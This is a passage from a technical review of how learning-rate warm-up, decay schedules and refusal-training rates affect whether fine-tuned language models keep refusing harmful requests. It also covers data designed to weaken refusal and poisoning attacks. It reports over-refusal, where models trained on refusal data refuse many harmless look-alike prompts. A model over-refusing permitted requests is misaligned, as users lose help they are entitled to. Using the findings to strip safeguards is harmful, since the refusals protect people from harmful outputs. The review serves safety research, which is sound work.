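Warm-up didn't prevent serious damage to refusal when the training data taught the model to comply. On a set of explicitly harmful examples, compliance was 88.9 per cent without warm-up and 89.4 per cent with it. On two other sets designed to weaken refusal, warm-up reduced compliance from 79.5 to 44.8 per cent and from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent, but the models were still badly damaged. With all three sets, the loss rewards compliance at every step, so warm-up can only delay the change. With harmless data, the loss doesn't keep pushing refusal down, so damage avoided at the start may never happen.

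### Could it be noise?

Qi and colleagues report a spread of 2.5 points over three rounds for the Samsum run without warm-up, and 1.4 for the SQL run. The chat model has a spread even before fine-tuning, so the rounds may be repeated tests of one model, not separate training runs. Qi and colleagues report no spread for the runs with warm-up. Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 26 points between seeds, so a 20-point gap from a single pair of runs would be somewhat uncertain.

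Other runs in the paper reduce that doubt. Qi and colleagues mainly propose a new loss that limits changes to the first few answer tokens, and they also trained models on this loss with and without warm-up. On Samsum, compliance was 23.1 per cent without warm-up and 3.2 per cent with it, almost the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. A version of the loss with a weak limit on every token, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning, reached 3.9 per cent with warm-up. The Samsum result therefore holds across several training runs. The SQL result is less consistent, because the new loss kept compliance at 2.0 per cent without warm-up.

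These figures also affect how to read the paper's main results, which compare fine-tuning with both the new loss and warm-up against ordinary fine-tuning with neither. On Samsum that comparison shows a fall from 23.4 to 3.2 per cent, but warm-up alone accounts for nearly all of it. Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss contributes most of the improvement, which is true for the explicitly harmful examples but not for Samsum.

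The warm-up setting also matters when reproducing the comparison. The example commands in a public copy of Qi and colleagues' code turn warm-up on for ordinary fine-tuning, but the ordinary runs in the paper's main results did not use it. Running the SQL command unchanged should therefore give compliance near 3 per cent, not 15.

### The same total distance, in a different order

One possible explanation for the effect of warm-up is simply that it reduces the total amount of stepping. A linear warm-up over ten steps uses 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 times the peak learning rate. These add up to 5.5 full-size steps instead of 10, so warm-up removes 4.5. (If the first step counts as zero, as in some software, it removes 5.5.) The table gives the running total in full-size steps, with a constant rate after the warm-up.

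| After step | No warm-up | Ten-step warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 600 | 600 | 595.5 |

Over 600 steps the reduction is 0.75 per cent, far too small to explain a fall in compliance from 23.4 to 3.8 per cent.

Neither the paper nor the example commands specify the schedule that followed the warm-up. The code uses Hugging Face's training library, which by default decays the learning rate linearly to zero. If Qi and colleagues kept that default, warm-up barely changed the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A linear rise followed by a linear fall forms a triangle, whose area depends on the peak learning rate and the number of steps but not on when the peak occurs. Both runs would then add up to about 300 steps at the peak rate.

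So the order of the steps must matter. On Samsum, the model trained without warm-up was answering 22 per cent of the harmful instructions by step 10. By step 15, the steps in the run with warm-up add up to more than those 10 steps, yet its model answers only 3.8 per cent at the end of the run.

Overshooting is one possible reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weight needs to move by 3×10⁻⁶ for the model to start its answers in the new style. AdamW's first step moves it by 2×10⁻⁵ without warm-up, nearly seven times the distance needed, and by 2×10⁻⁶ with warm-up. Later steps would correct the overshoot's effect on the task but not its effect on refusal. Warm-up would also let the model change how it starts its answers in small steps, so that the first-token gradients have shrunk by the time the learning rate peaks.

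Unreliable averages are a weaker explanation here because Qi and colleagues set AdamW's $\beta_1$ to 0.5 instead of the usual 0.9. At that setting, a noisy weight's first step is less than twice as long as its typical step later in the run, which is about 0.58 of the learning rate. The same setting lowers Kalra and Barkeshli's stability limit from $38/\eta$ to $6/\eta$, which makes overshooting more likely, so warm-up may matter less at the usual setting. Recording the loss over the first ten steps would help, because a jump in the runs without warm-up would suggest overshooting.

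### Does it work for other models?

Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Without warm-up, this model complied with 2.1 per cent of the harmful instructions after training on Samsum, against 23.4 per cent for the original. That supports the idea that refusal is fragile when it depends on the first few words. Warm-up lowered the rate to 0.6 per cent on Samsum, and from 3.8 to 1.5 per cent on SQL. Both changes are in the expected direction, but each amounts to fewer than ten answers, and both come from the same underlying model.

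The paper's other chat model, Gemma, lost hardly any refusal without warm-up. Its compliance rose from 1.8 per cent to between 2.0 and 2.9 per cent after fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets. Gemma's learning rate was 5×10⁻⁶, a quarter of Llama's, which may be enough to explain the small change. Gemma also started much closer to the target on SQL, with a task score of 88.0 before fine-tuning, compared with Llama's 14.9. If its answers already began in roughly the right way, the first-token gradients would have been smaller.

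No one seems to have published a replication of the warm-up comparison on another model. Refusal still weakened in several later experiments that used warm-up, including those of Cao and colleagues, with 3 per cent of the steps, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues, with 5 per cent. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used the longest warm-up, 10 per cent of the fine-tuning run, in *Unforgotten Safety*, which compared ways of preserving refusal. They first taught the pre-trained Llama-2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA at rank 8 for three epochs, with a batch size of 5, a peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and a cosine schedule.

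| Training data | Examples | Warm-up steps | Harmful compliance (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5,000 | 300 of 3,000 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 5,000 | 300 of 3,000 | 6.2 | 95.4 |
| Python code | 10,000 | 600 of 6,000 | 46.4 | 20.7 |

After fine-tuning on GSM8K with a 300-step warm-up, the model's compliance averaged 66.0 per cent across three sets of harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Qi and colleagues' model reached only 3.3 per cent after training on the same kind of data without warm-up. The judges, prompts and training methods differ, but the gap is so large that the starting models are probably the main reason. Qi and colleagues started from Meta's chat model, which had far more extensive safety training than the 10,000 examples used for the other model. Warm-up may not preserve refusal that was weak before fine-tuning.

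These results don't show that warm-up is useless in such cases. None of the three studies included a run without warm-up, and refusal might have weakened even more without it. Alssum and colleagues' runs were also long. Their GSM8K run had 2,700 steps after the warm-up in which refusal could drift, and warm-up has no obvious way of preventing such slow damage.

Warm-ups given as percentages are also hard to compare. Cao and colleagues' 3 per cent warm-up lasted 6 steps and covered 48 examples, while Qi and colleagues' 10 steps covered 640 and Alssum and colleagues' 300 steps covered 1,500. If warm-up works by letting the model adjust the openings of its responses gently, the number of steps and examples should matter more than the share of the run. Warm-up may add less with LoRA, which already starts gently, but nobody has tested whether its effect on refusal is smaller with LoRA.

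### Warm-up that adapts to the loss

Researchers are still developing new kinds of warm-up, mostly with accuracy in mind. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Start*, propose sensitivity-aware warm-up, which adjusts the learning rate according to how erratically the loss responds to it. After each step they compare the latest changes in learning rate and loss with the previous ones, and compute a score $S_t$ from 0 (smooth) to 1 (erratic), averaged over a few steps. The learning rate then rises by

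$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \gamma\,\bigl(1+\alpha(1-S_t)\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ is the increase per step in an ordinary linear warm-up and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The warm-up ends early if the score stops changing. The method also scales the loss up when the score is high and down when it is low.

Chen and colleagues borrowed Peng and colleagues' term "safety basin" but didn't measure refusal. They tested RoBERTa-base, an older model for classifying text, on six language tasks and the pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B on four of them, with five seeds. They reported task scores and training time. Their method beat ordinary warm-up on all the tasks, raising Llama's average accuracy from 89.7 to 91.1 per cent.

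Their results show that a missing warm-up can be obvious from accuracy alone. On one task with two possible answers, RoBERTa, trained at a peak rate of 10⁻⁴, scored 50.5 per cent without warm-up, no better than guessing, and 90.2 per cent with it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained at a fifth of that rate, the missing warm-up was visible only in the refusals.

It's hard to predict what sensitivity-aware warm-up would do to a chat model. Since $\alpha$ is positive and $S_t$ never exceeds 1, the learning rate always rises at least as fast as in a linear warm-up. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rises 1.1 times as fast when $S_t$ is 0.8 and 1.4 times as fast when $S_t$ is 0.2. Chen and colleagues also want the model to escape narrow basins near its starting point and reach wider ones farther away. That may improve accuracy, but if refusal survives only near the aligned weights, moving away from them would harm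 safety. Ending the warm-up early can leave the peak rate below its target, though, which would probably help preserve refusal.

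## Decay schedules: cosine, linear and constant

Warm-up covers only the first few steps of a run, and the decay schedule sets the learning rate for the rest. Switching schedules changes both the learning rate summed over all steps and how that total is spread across the run.

In Cao and colleagues' 200-step recipe, the learning rates summed over all steps equal 100 times the peak rate with cosine or linear decay to zero, about 110 times with cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, and 197.5 times with a constant rate. So if a constant-rate run refuses less than a run with the same peak and cosine decay to zero, the nearly doubled total could explain the whole difference.

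Multiplying the constant run's peak by 100/197.5, which lowers it from 2×10⁻⁴ to 1.01×10⁻⁴, would match the sums. Stopping the constant run after about 102 steps would also match them, but the model would then train on only half the data.

Equal sums still don't guarantee equal movement. For a weight whose gradient flips sign at random, the typical distance is closer to

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \eta_t^2}$$

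which gives more weight to the large steps near the peak.

| Schedule | Peak rate | Sum of rates | Typical random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 0.0200 | 0.0017 |
| Linear | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 0.0200 | 0.0016 |
| Constant, same peak | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 0.0395 | 0.0028 |
| Constant, same sum as cosine | 1.01×10⁻⁴ | 0.0200 | 0.0014 |
| Constant, same drift as cosine | 1.23×10⁻⁴ | 0.0244 | 0.0017 |

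A fair test of how the schedule affects refusal needs at least three runs: cosine, constant at the same peak, and constant at about half the peak. If refusal depends mainly on the peak learning rate, the first two runs should have similar refusal rates. If it depends mainly on the learning rate summed over all steps, the cosine run should be closer to the constant run at half the peak.

### What decay does for accuracy

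Evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked answers, then tested it on GSM8K. Leaving out the warm-up made little difference at any batch size, but the decay schedule shifted accuracy by about 5 per cent. Their wording leaves the direction unclear, but they call scheduling critical and kept cosine as their default, so removing decay almost certainly reduced accuracy.

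That result is less certain than the paper's main results, which average three seeds. It may also reflect both the schedule's shape and the learning rate summed over all steps. If the constant runs used a peak suited to cosine, that sum was about twice as large as in the cosine runs, and a lower peak might have closed part of the gap.

Lee and Lee also point out that *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja et al., 2025) found that schedules and warm-up hardly affect performance in supervised fine-tuning. That paper studied full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, which may explain the disagreement. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing around the minimum until the last step, and they bounce farther when the rate is higher. Decay reduces the bouncing and lets the weights settle. This could matter more for LoRA because it uses higher learning rates.

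### What decay might do for refusal

No published experiment seems to vary the decay schedule alone and measure refusal after harmless fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation. The closest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which compares constant and linearly decaying learning rates and attributes a difference in results to the small rate at the end of the decay. But that paper studies behaviour taught directly by corrupted training examples, not the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on data unrelated to refusal. Any claim that cosine decay protects refusal is therefore an inference.

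As a rough guide, in the toy model with one number for the task and one for refusal, decay helps preserve refusal, but less than lowering the peak learning rate does. With 500 steps at a constant rate of 0.1, about 65 per cent of runs lose refusal. Cosine decay from the same peak lowers that to about 47 per cent, and the model still learns the task. A constant rate of 0.05, which adds up to the same total over the run as the cosine schedule, lowers it to 37 per cent.

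Cosine decay can prevent only damage that would have come late, because about 82 per cent of the learning rate, summed over all steps, falls in the first half of the run. In Cao and colleagues' runs, most of the drop in the separation between harmful and harmless requests had happened by step 25. At that point the cosine schedule was still at 98 per cent of its peak and its summed learning rate was within 1 per cent of a constant schedule's, so switching to a constant rate could hardly have changed that early loss.

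Compliance rose later, so decay had more chance to affect it, but it rose by only 2 points after step 100. The damage may have been largely done by then, or it may have slowed because the learning rate was falling. A run with a constant learning rate would distinguish these explanations.

High learning rates do harm even when held constant, so decay isn't the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four pre-trained models of about one billion weights on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour. They held the rate constant after warm-up so that the schedule wouldn't confound the comparison. Among models that had reached the same training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. The study didn't test refusal.

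They also measured how far the models' internal representations rotated away from the originals. A step twice as long rotated them about twice as far but lowered the loss by less than twice as much. The same happens with the one-weight loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. Starting from $\theta = 1$, a learning rate of 0.2 moves the weight by 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.18. A rate of 0.8 moves it by 0.8, four times as far, but lowers the loss by 0.48, only 2.7 times as much. Small steps therefore lower the loss more for the same amount of internal change, which is a reason to think that the late part of a decay schedule improves accuracy with little change to the representations.

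### Raising the rate as the loss falls

Cosine and linear schedules use their largest steps soon after warm-up, when the model still fits the new data badly. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose nearly the opposite. Their schedule, FINCH, starts low and raises the learning rate as the loss falls:

$$\eta_i = \frac{c}{\sqrt{A_i}} \qquad \text{(capped at } 5\times10^{-5}\text{)}$$

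Here $A_i$ is a running average of the loss on recent batches, and $c$ is a constant chosen by trying several values. A small number added to the average prevents division by zero. If the average loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles, and it doubles again when the average reaches 0.25, unless the rate hits its cap first.

The formula comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks:

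$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The proof shows that the gradient can't be larger than a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}$, so a batch that the model already fits well can't move the weights far. Making the rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}$ then holds the bound steady throughout the run.

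This argument works for plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, where a high loss doesn't by itself produce a longer step. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this. A simpler explanation of why the method works may be that the loss is usually highest at the start, so the schedule acts as a warm-up that lasts as long as the data require.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was taught facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning used a 5 per cent warm-up and cosine decay. The last three rows give changes from the original model, in percentage points.

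| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, small learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new facts (53.5 before) | 83.5 | 65.8 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −19.6 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −9.4 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Average of four general tests | −9.6 | −1.5 | +0.1 |

FINCH also reduced the drop in the TruthfulQA score from 13.9 points to 2.6. On a test of spotting invented answers, the model gained 3.3 points instead of losing 9.8. Its stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, but the decline was smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B. Across six combinations of model and task, FINCH reduced the total decline in general ability from 61.9 points to 3.9.

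The comparison probably overstates FINCH's advantage. Prashant and colleagues picked the ordinary run with the best accuracy on the new task, regardless of forgetting, and required the small-rate run to keep forgetting below 2 points on validation tests. A cosine run between those extremes might have kept most of the accuracy and more of the old abilities, as happened in several of Joshi and colleagues' sweeps. The peak rates may also differ, since FINCH has a cap and the ordinary runs could go up to 10⁻⁴.

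Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs decay to keep its old abilities. FINCH tends to use its highest rates near the end of the run, yet these models forgot very little. That fits the warm-up results, in which the size of the earliest steps mattered most. Prashant and colleagues didn't measure refusal, so it is unknown whether their schedule also preserves it.

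### A checkpoint is not a finished run

Researchers often save a checkpoint after every epoch and treat each one as the result of a full training run of that length. This is misleading with a decaying schedule, because the learning rate is still high when the early checkpoints are saved.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for five epochs with linear decay and a 5 per cent warm-up, which gives the figures below. The last two columns give the learning rate summed over training steps, expressed as the equivalent number of epochs at the peak rate.

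| After epoch | Learning rate (% of peak) | Stepping so far | Stepping in a finished run of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 63 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 42 | 2.08 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 21 | 2.39 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

By the first checkpoint, the total step size is already about 1.6 times that of a finished one-epoch run. The fifth epoch adds 4 per cent of the full run's total step size, so any change during that epoch comes from very small steps.

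This affects Vishnubhotla and colleagues' finding that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, the two larger models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the smaller Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest Llama model ended up more harmful on average. Accuracy kept rising for nearly all models and tasks, so a developer would be most likely to choose the last checkpoint, which was also safer than the early ones. They suggest that more epochs help both accuracy and safety, but add that it is unclear why safety recovers.

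The decay itself may have caused the fall in harmfulness. Harmfulness rose while the learning rate was above about 63 per cent of its peak and fell as the rate dropped to zero. If large steps were keeping the weights away from a point where the model both did the task and refused, smaller steps would let them settle there. This explanation requires some pull back towards refusal. The toy model has no such pull, so decay stops the drift in that model but can't reverse it.

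Overfitting can also affect the harmfulness score. A model that has memorised its training answers may reply to harmful requests in the style of those answers, without giving any help. Llama Guard may score such replies as safer or as more harmful, depending on their format. After ARC training, one-letter replies raised the score. A falling score doesn't always mean that refusals have returned, as the results for the smallest Llama model on Alpaca show.

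The extra passes over the data might themselves restore refusal, whatever the learning rate. To test this, researchers could train for five epochs at a constant rate and save a checkpoint after each. From every checkpoint, they could start a short side run that lowers the rate to zero. If harmfulness falls during the constant-rate run, decay isn't needed for the recovery. If it falls only in the side runs, decay is probably the cause. They would need to read a sample of answers, or use a scorer that recognises incoherent text, to rule out overfitting to a format.

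### How the pre-training schedule changes the starting point

How well a model tolerates a given fine-tuning rate depends partly on the learning rates its developers used in pre-training. They normally lower the rate towards the end, to between zero and a tenth of its peak, because this improves the pre-trained model. Three sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that lowering the rate also makes the model easier to damage later.

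The proposed reason is curvature. Because plain gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, training at a high rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions. When the rate falls to a tenth, the limit rises tenfold, and the weights can enter much sharper regions. A fine-tuning step that would have been harmless before the decay may then do real damage. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage as

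$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in that direction. If the curvature doubles, the same amount of forgetting occurs after about 71 per cent of the distance. The approximation becomes looser at high fine-tuning rates, where it usually predicts more forgetting than occurs.

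Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the most direct remedy, leaving out the decay. They pre-trained models with one and eight billion weights under several schedules, then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The eight-billion model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay before fine-tuning, and 1.1 points above it afterwards. The one-billion model without decay went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead. These leads are small, but the same reversal occurred when they added a second stage of pre-training and when they trained the smaller model on two trillion tokens. In the one-billion models, the loss was two to three times as sharply curved with decay as without it.

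Rofin and colleagues looked at when the change happens by fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Its learning rate was constant for most of pre-training and decayed at the end. Forgetting and their estimate of curvature both rose suddenly once the decay began. The timing suggests that the decay may be a cause, but they say they can't claim causation. Developers often change the training data in the same phase, which could also contribute.

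Watts and colleagues varied the schedule in small models with 20 to 150 million weights. In their tests at 60 million, decaying the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of pre-training gave the best pre-trained model, but decaying it over the last 5 per cent gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. Higher peak rates in pre-training also reduced later forgetting, even when they made the pre-trained model worse, whereas high rates in fine-tuning seem to be harmful.

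They then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces curvature directly by training the model to have a low loss even after a small, damaging change to its weights. They used it for a final 50 billion tokens of pre-training on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion weights. At equal fine-tuning loss, this model forgot 31 per cent less than the standard version after training on mathematics problems and 35 per cent less after training on general instructions, but no less after training on text about music.

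None of the three teams measured refusal. Yano and colleagues came closest by using TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy. The teams' findings may not carry over to refusal, because a pre-trained model hasn't learned to refuse. Developers add refusals in later training, which has its own learning-rate schedule, and flatness in the pre-training loss is weak evidence of how sharply refusal changes around the final weights.

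## Training refusal in: learning rates when refusals are in the data

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse more often, using data that pair harmful requests with refusals. Learning to refuse then lowers the loss. A learning rate that is too small can leave the model still complying with harmful requests, whereas small learning rates were usually safer when the data were harmless.

| Possible failure | Evidence that the learning rate causes it |
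|---|---|
| The rate is too low and the model barely learns to refuse | One comparison of three rates |
| The rate is too high and the model refuses harmless requests | The same comparison, but only weakly |
| The rate is too high and the model loses accuracy | Expected from results on harmless data |
| The model learns refusal as a fixed opening phrase | Chat models do this, but the link to the rate is untested |

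There is little evidence on how the learning rate matters when refusals are in the data, because most of the experiments below vary the data and use a single learning rate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for example, trains three models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights to refuse, using LoRA with a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴ and a 3 per cent warm-up.

### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took pre-trained models with no safety training and fine-tuned them on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without the safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them made its answers much less harmful and hardly changed its general ability.

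| Safety examples | BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 500 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

(AlpacaEval asks a judge model to choose between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model.)

But with 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. None of the scores in the table reflect these refusals.

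Every run used LoRA at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴ with a batch size of 128. At a fixed rate, adding safety examples trains the model more strongly towards refusal. With 2,000 of them, an average batch contains about 12, and with 100 it contains fewer than one. A lower rate might have reduced the over-refusal, but it would also have slowed the rest of the model's learning.

In the 2023 learning-rate comparison on Alpaca, researchers added the same safety examples to data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused most harmful requests. One epoch on Alpaca alone raised the share of 330 harmful test instructions it fully complied with from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. With 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples added, the share was 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 per cent. With a test this small, the differences among those three are within the noise, so the first 250 examples seem to have provided nearly all the benefit.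 Even with 1,000, compliance was about four times as high as before fine-tuning. OpenAI's service didn't let the researchers set the learning rate, so they couldn't test whether another rate would have made the extra examples more useful.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Over-refusal was more severe in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports training on adversarial prompts alone. In an eight-billion-parameter model, this training cut compliance with WildJailbreak's harmful prompts from 11.5 per cent to 2–3 per cent, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts in the same elaborate style from 20–22 per cent to 74–84 per cent. In a three-billion-parameter model, refusals of these harmless prompts rose from 14–22 per cent to 90–94 per cent. A control run on the larger model with the same amount of computation had at most a sixth of the effect, so LoRA training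 in general can't explain the jump.

Adding harmless prompts that look harmful, with helpful answers, reduces the problem. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after training it to follow instructions but not to refuse. All three runs below used 2,400 examples and the same training settings. The scores are averages over several tests.

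| Training data | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1 | 56.5 |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4 | 18.1 |
| Half of each | 4.4 | 27.7 |

Replacing half the harmful prompts with look-alikes roughly halved over-refusal and added only 2.3 points of unsafe answers.

Another toy model helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. Let the tendency to refuse be $s+\tfrac12 d$ for harmful requests and $s-\tfrac12 d$ for harmless look-alikes. The number $s$ represents what the two have in common, such as alarming words, and $d$ represents what distinguishes them. Both numbers start at zero. The target is 1 for harmful requests, which make up a share $p$ of the data, and 0 for look-alikes:

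$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{p}{2}\left(s+\tfrac12 d-1\right)^2 + \tfrac{1-p}{2}\left(s-\tfrac12 d\right)^2$$

If the data contain only harmful requests ($p=1$), the refusal tendency on look-alikes is 0.6 after a long enough run. Changing the learning rate doesn't reduce this tendency, because nothing in the loss lowers it. If one example in ten is a look-alike ($p=0.9$), the tendency after 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent depends on the learning rate.

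| Learning rate | Tendency to refuse harmful requests | Tendency to refuse look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.003 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

At a rate of 0.003, the model has nearly learned to refuse harmful requests, but its tendency to refuse look-alikes is near its peak. The shared number $s$ grows first because it has more influence on the result, and $d$ catches up later. Over-refusal can therefore come from a learning rate that is too low or a run that is too short. The toy model has no random noise, so it can't show what damage a very high rate might do.

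### A controlled experiment

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, saw temporary over-refusal of this kind in tiny two-layer transformers. Each input contains four strings of symbols, each followed by a copy of either its first or its last symbol. The task is to infer which rule applies and use it on a fifth string.

After pre-training the networks on both tasks, Bruijns and colleagues trained them to refuse one and keep doing the other. The correct output was a refusal in 90 per cent of the new examples, and the other 10 per cent were ordinary examples of the task to keep. The learning rate was 1×10⁻⁵, a thirtieth of the pre-training rate, and the run lasted about 940 steps. They measured refusal on each task separately and accuracy on the task to keep.

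The outcome depended on the order in which the networks had first met the two tasks. Some had started mostly with one task and met more of the other gradually. These learned to refuse the chosen task and went on doing the other correctly. Others had seen both equally often from the start, and they began by refusing both. Their accuracy on the task to keep fell, then recovered as training continued. (Only 22 of the 100 networks in this group had learned both tasks well enough for the comparison, while all 100 in the gradual group had.)

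The likely reason is that the networks trained equally on both tasks used one internal pathway for them. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention block with its average, accuracy in these networks fell to 52 per cent on one task and 43 per cent on the other. In the gradual group, it fell to 2 per cent on one task and stayed at 99 per cent on the other. In terms of the toy model, $d$ has less influence when the two tasks share a pathway, so separating them takes longer.

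Both groups had the same refusal data and learning rate, so neither can explain the difference. Bruijns and colleagues also varied the learning rate, but apparently only in pre-training, so the best rate for the refusal stage remains unknown even in this simple setting. Large language models may also behave differently. Still, the recovery is a good reason to test over-refusal several times during a run, since a single early test would make a temporary problem look permanent.

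### Three learning rates for a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes TARS, a method that teaches them to consider whether a request is safe. TARS starts with supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning. The paper compares three learning rates for the supervised stage.

At 1×10⁻⁵ the model underfitted and had the worst trade-off between safety and refusal. At 1×10⁻⁴ the loss on held-out examples rose, a sign of overfitting, but the trade-off was slightly better than at 1×10⁻⁵. The trade-off was best at 3×10⁻⁵, where the model also refused least.

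The lowest rate did worst, unlike in most of the experiments on harmless data. One possible reason, based on the toy model, is that the run at 1×10⁻⁵ ended before the model had learned to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. However, the comparison has only three runs, and 3×10⁻⁵ was already the default for TARS, so the other settings may have suited that rate best. Separating the effect of a low rate from that of a short run would also require varying the number of steps.

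Teaching a reasoning model to refuse can also make it worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) follows models through two stages of training. Reasoning training improved their reasoning but weakened their safety, and safety training afterwards restored the safety but cost some of the reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance $J$ from the model before safety training, $\theta_0$, to the model after it, $\theta$:

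$$\text{safety tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Li and colleagues found a similar but small loss of accuracy in an ordinary chat model. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their mixed dataset, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 85.7 to 83.8 per cent and its MMLU score from 68.4 to 66.9, but its score on ARC science questions rose from 87.8 to 88.4.

A lower learning rate would probably reduce the safety tax, but perhaps only because the model had learned less refusal. To find out, researchers would have to compare runs that ended with the same level of harmful compliance. The remedies reviewed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) change the data or the training method rather than the learning rate. One uses shorter reasoning in the safety examples, and another freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

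### When refusal is only a phrase

A model can also learn to refuse in a way that works only if its answer starts with the right words. The clearest example is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which uses stock openings such as "I cannot". Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers teach refusal. People who write example refusals start refusing at once, and a harmful opening followed by a refusal would be unnatural to write. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. Neither explanation involves the learning rate. A high rate might strengthen the dependence on opening words, but that is speculation.

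Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ on 256 harmful instructions, to teach it to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. The refusal came at the start of the answer half the time and otherwise followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Each batch combined 16 of these examples with 64 harmless Alpaca instructions, which the original chat model had answered, so that the model's normal behaviour would change as little as possible. Training lasted ten epochs, or 160 steps.

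When given the opening of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening. The retrained model did so in 3 to 5 per cent. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent, but this may be noise, because the drop is about the size of the standard error on a test of 805 instructions. Qi and colleagues didn't report over-refusal, so some of the reduction in harmful answers could have come from the model becoming less willing to answer in general.

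The effect of the same learning rate on this model depended heavily on the data. Without warm-up, training on chat summaries at this rate badly weakened the model's refusals. In the recovery training, the loss directly rewarded refusals, and the harmless answers were ones the model would have given anyway.

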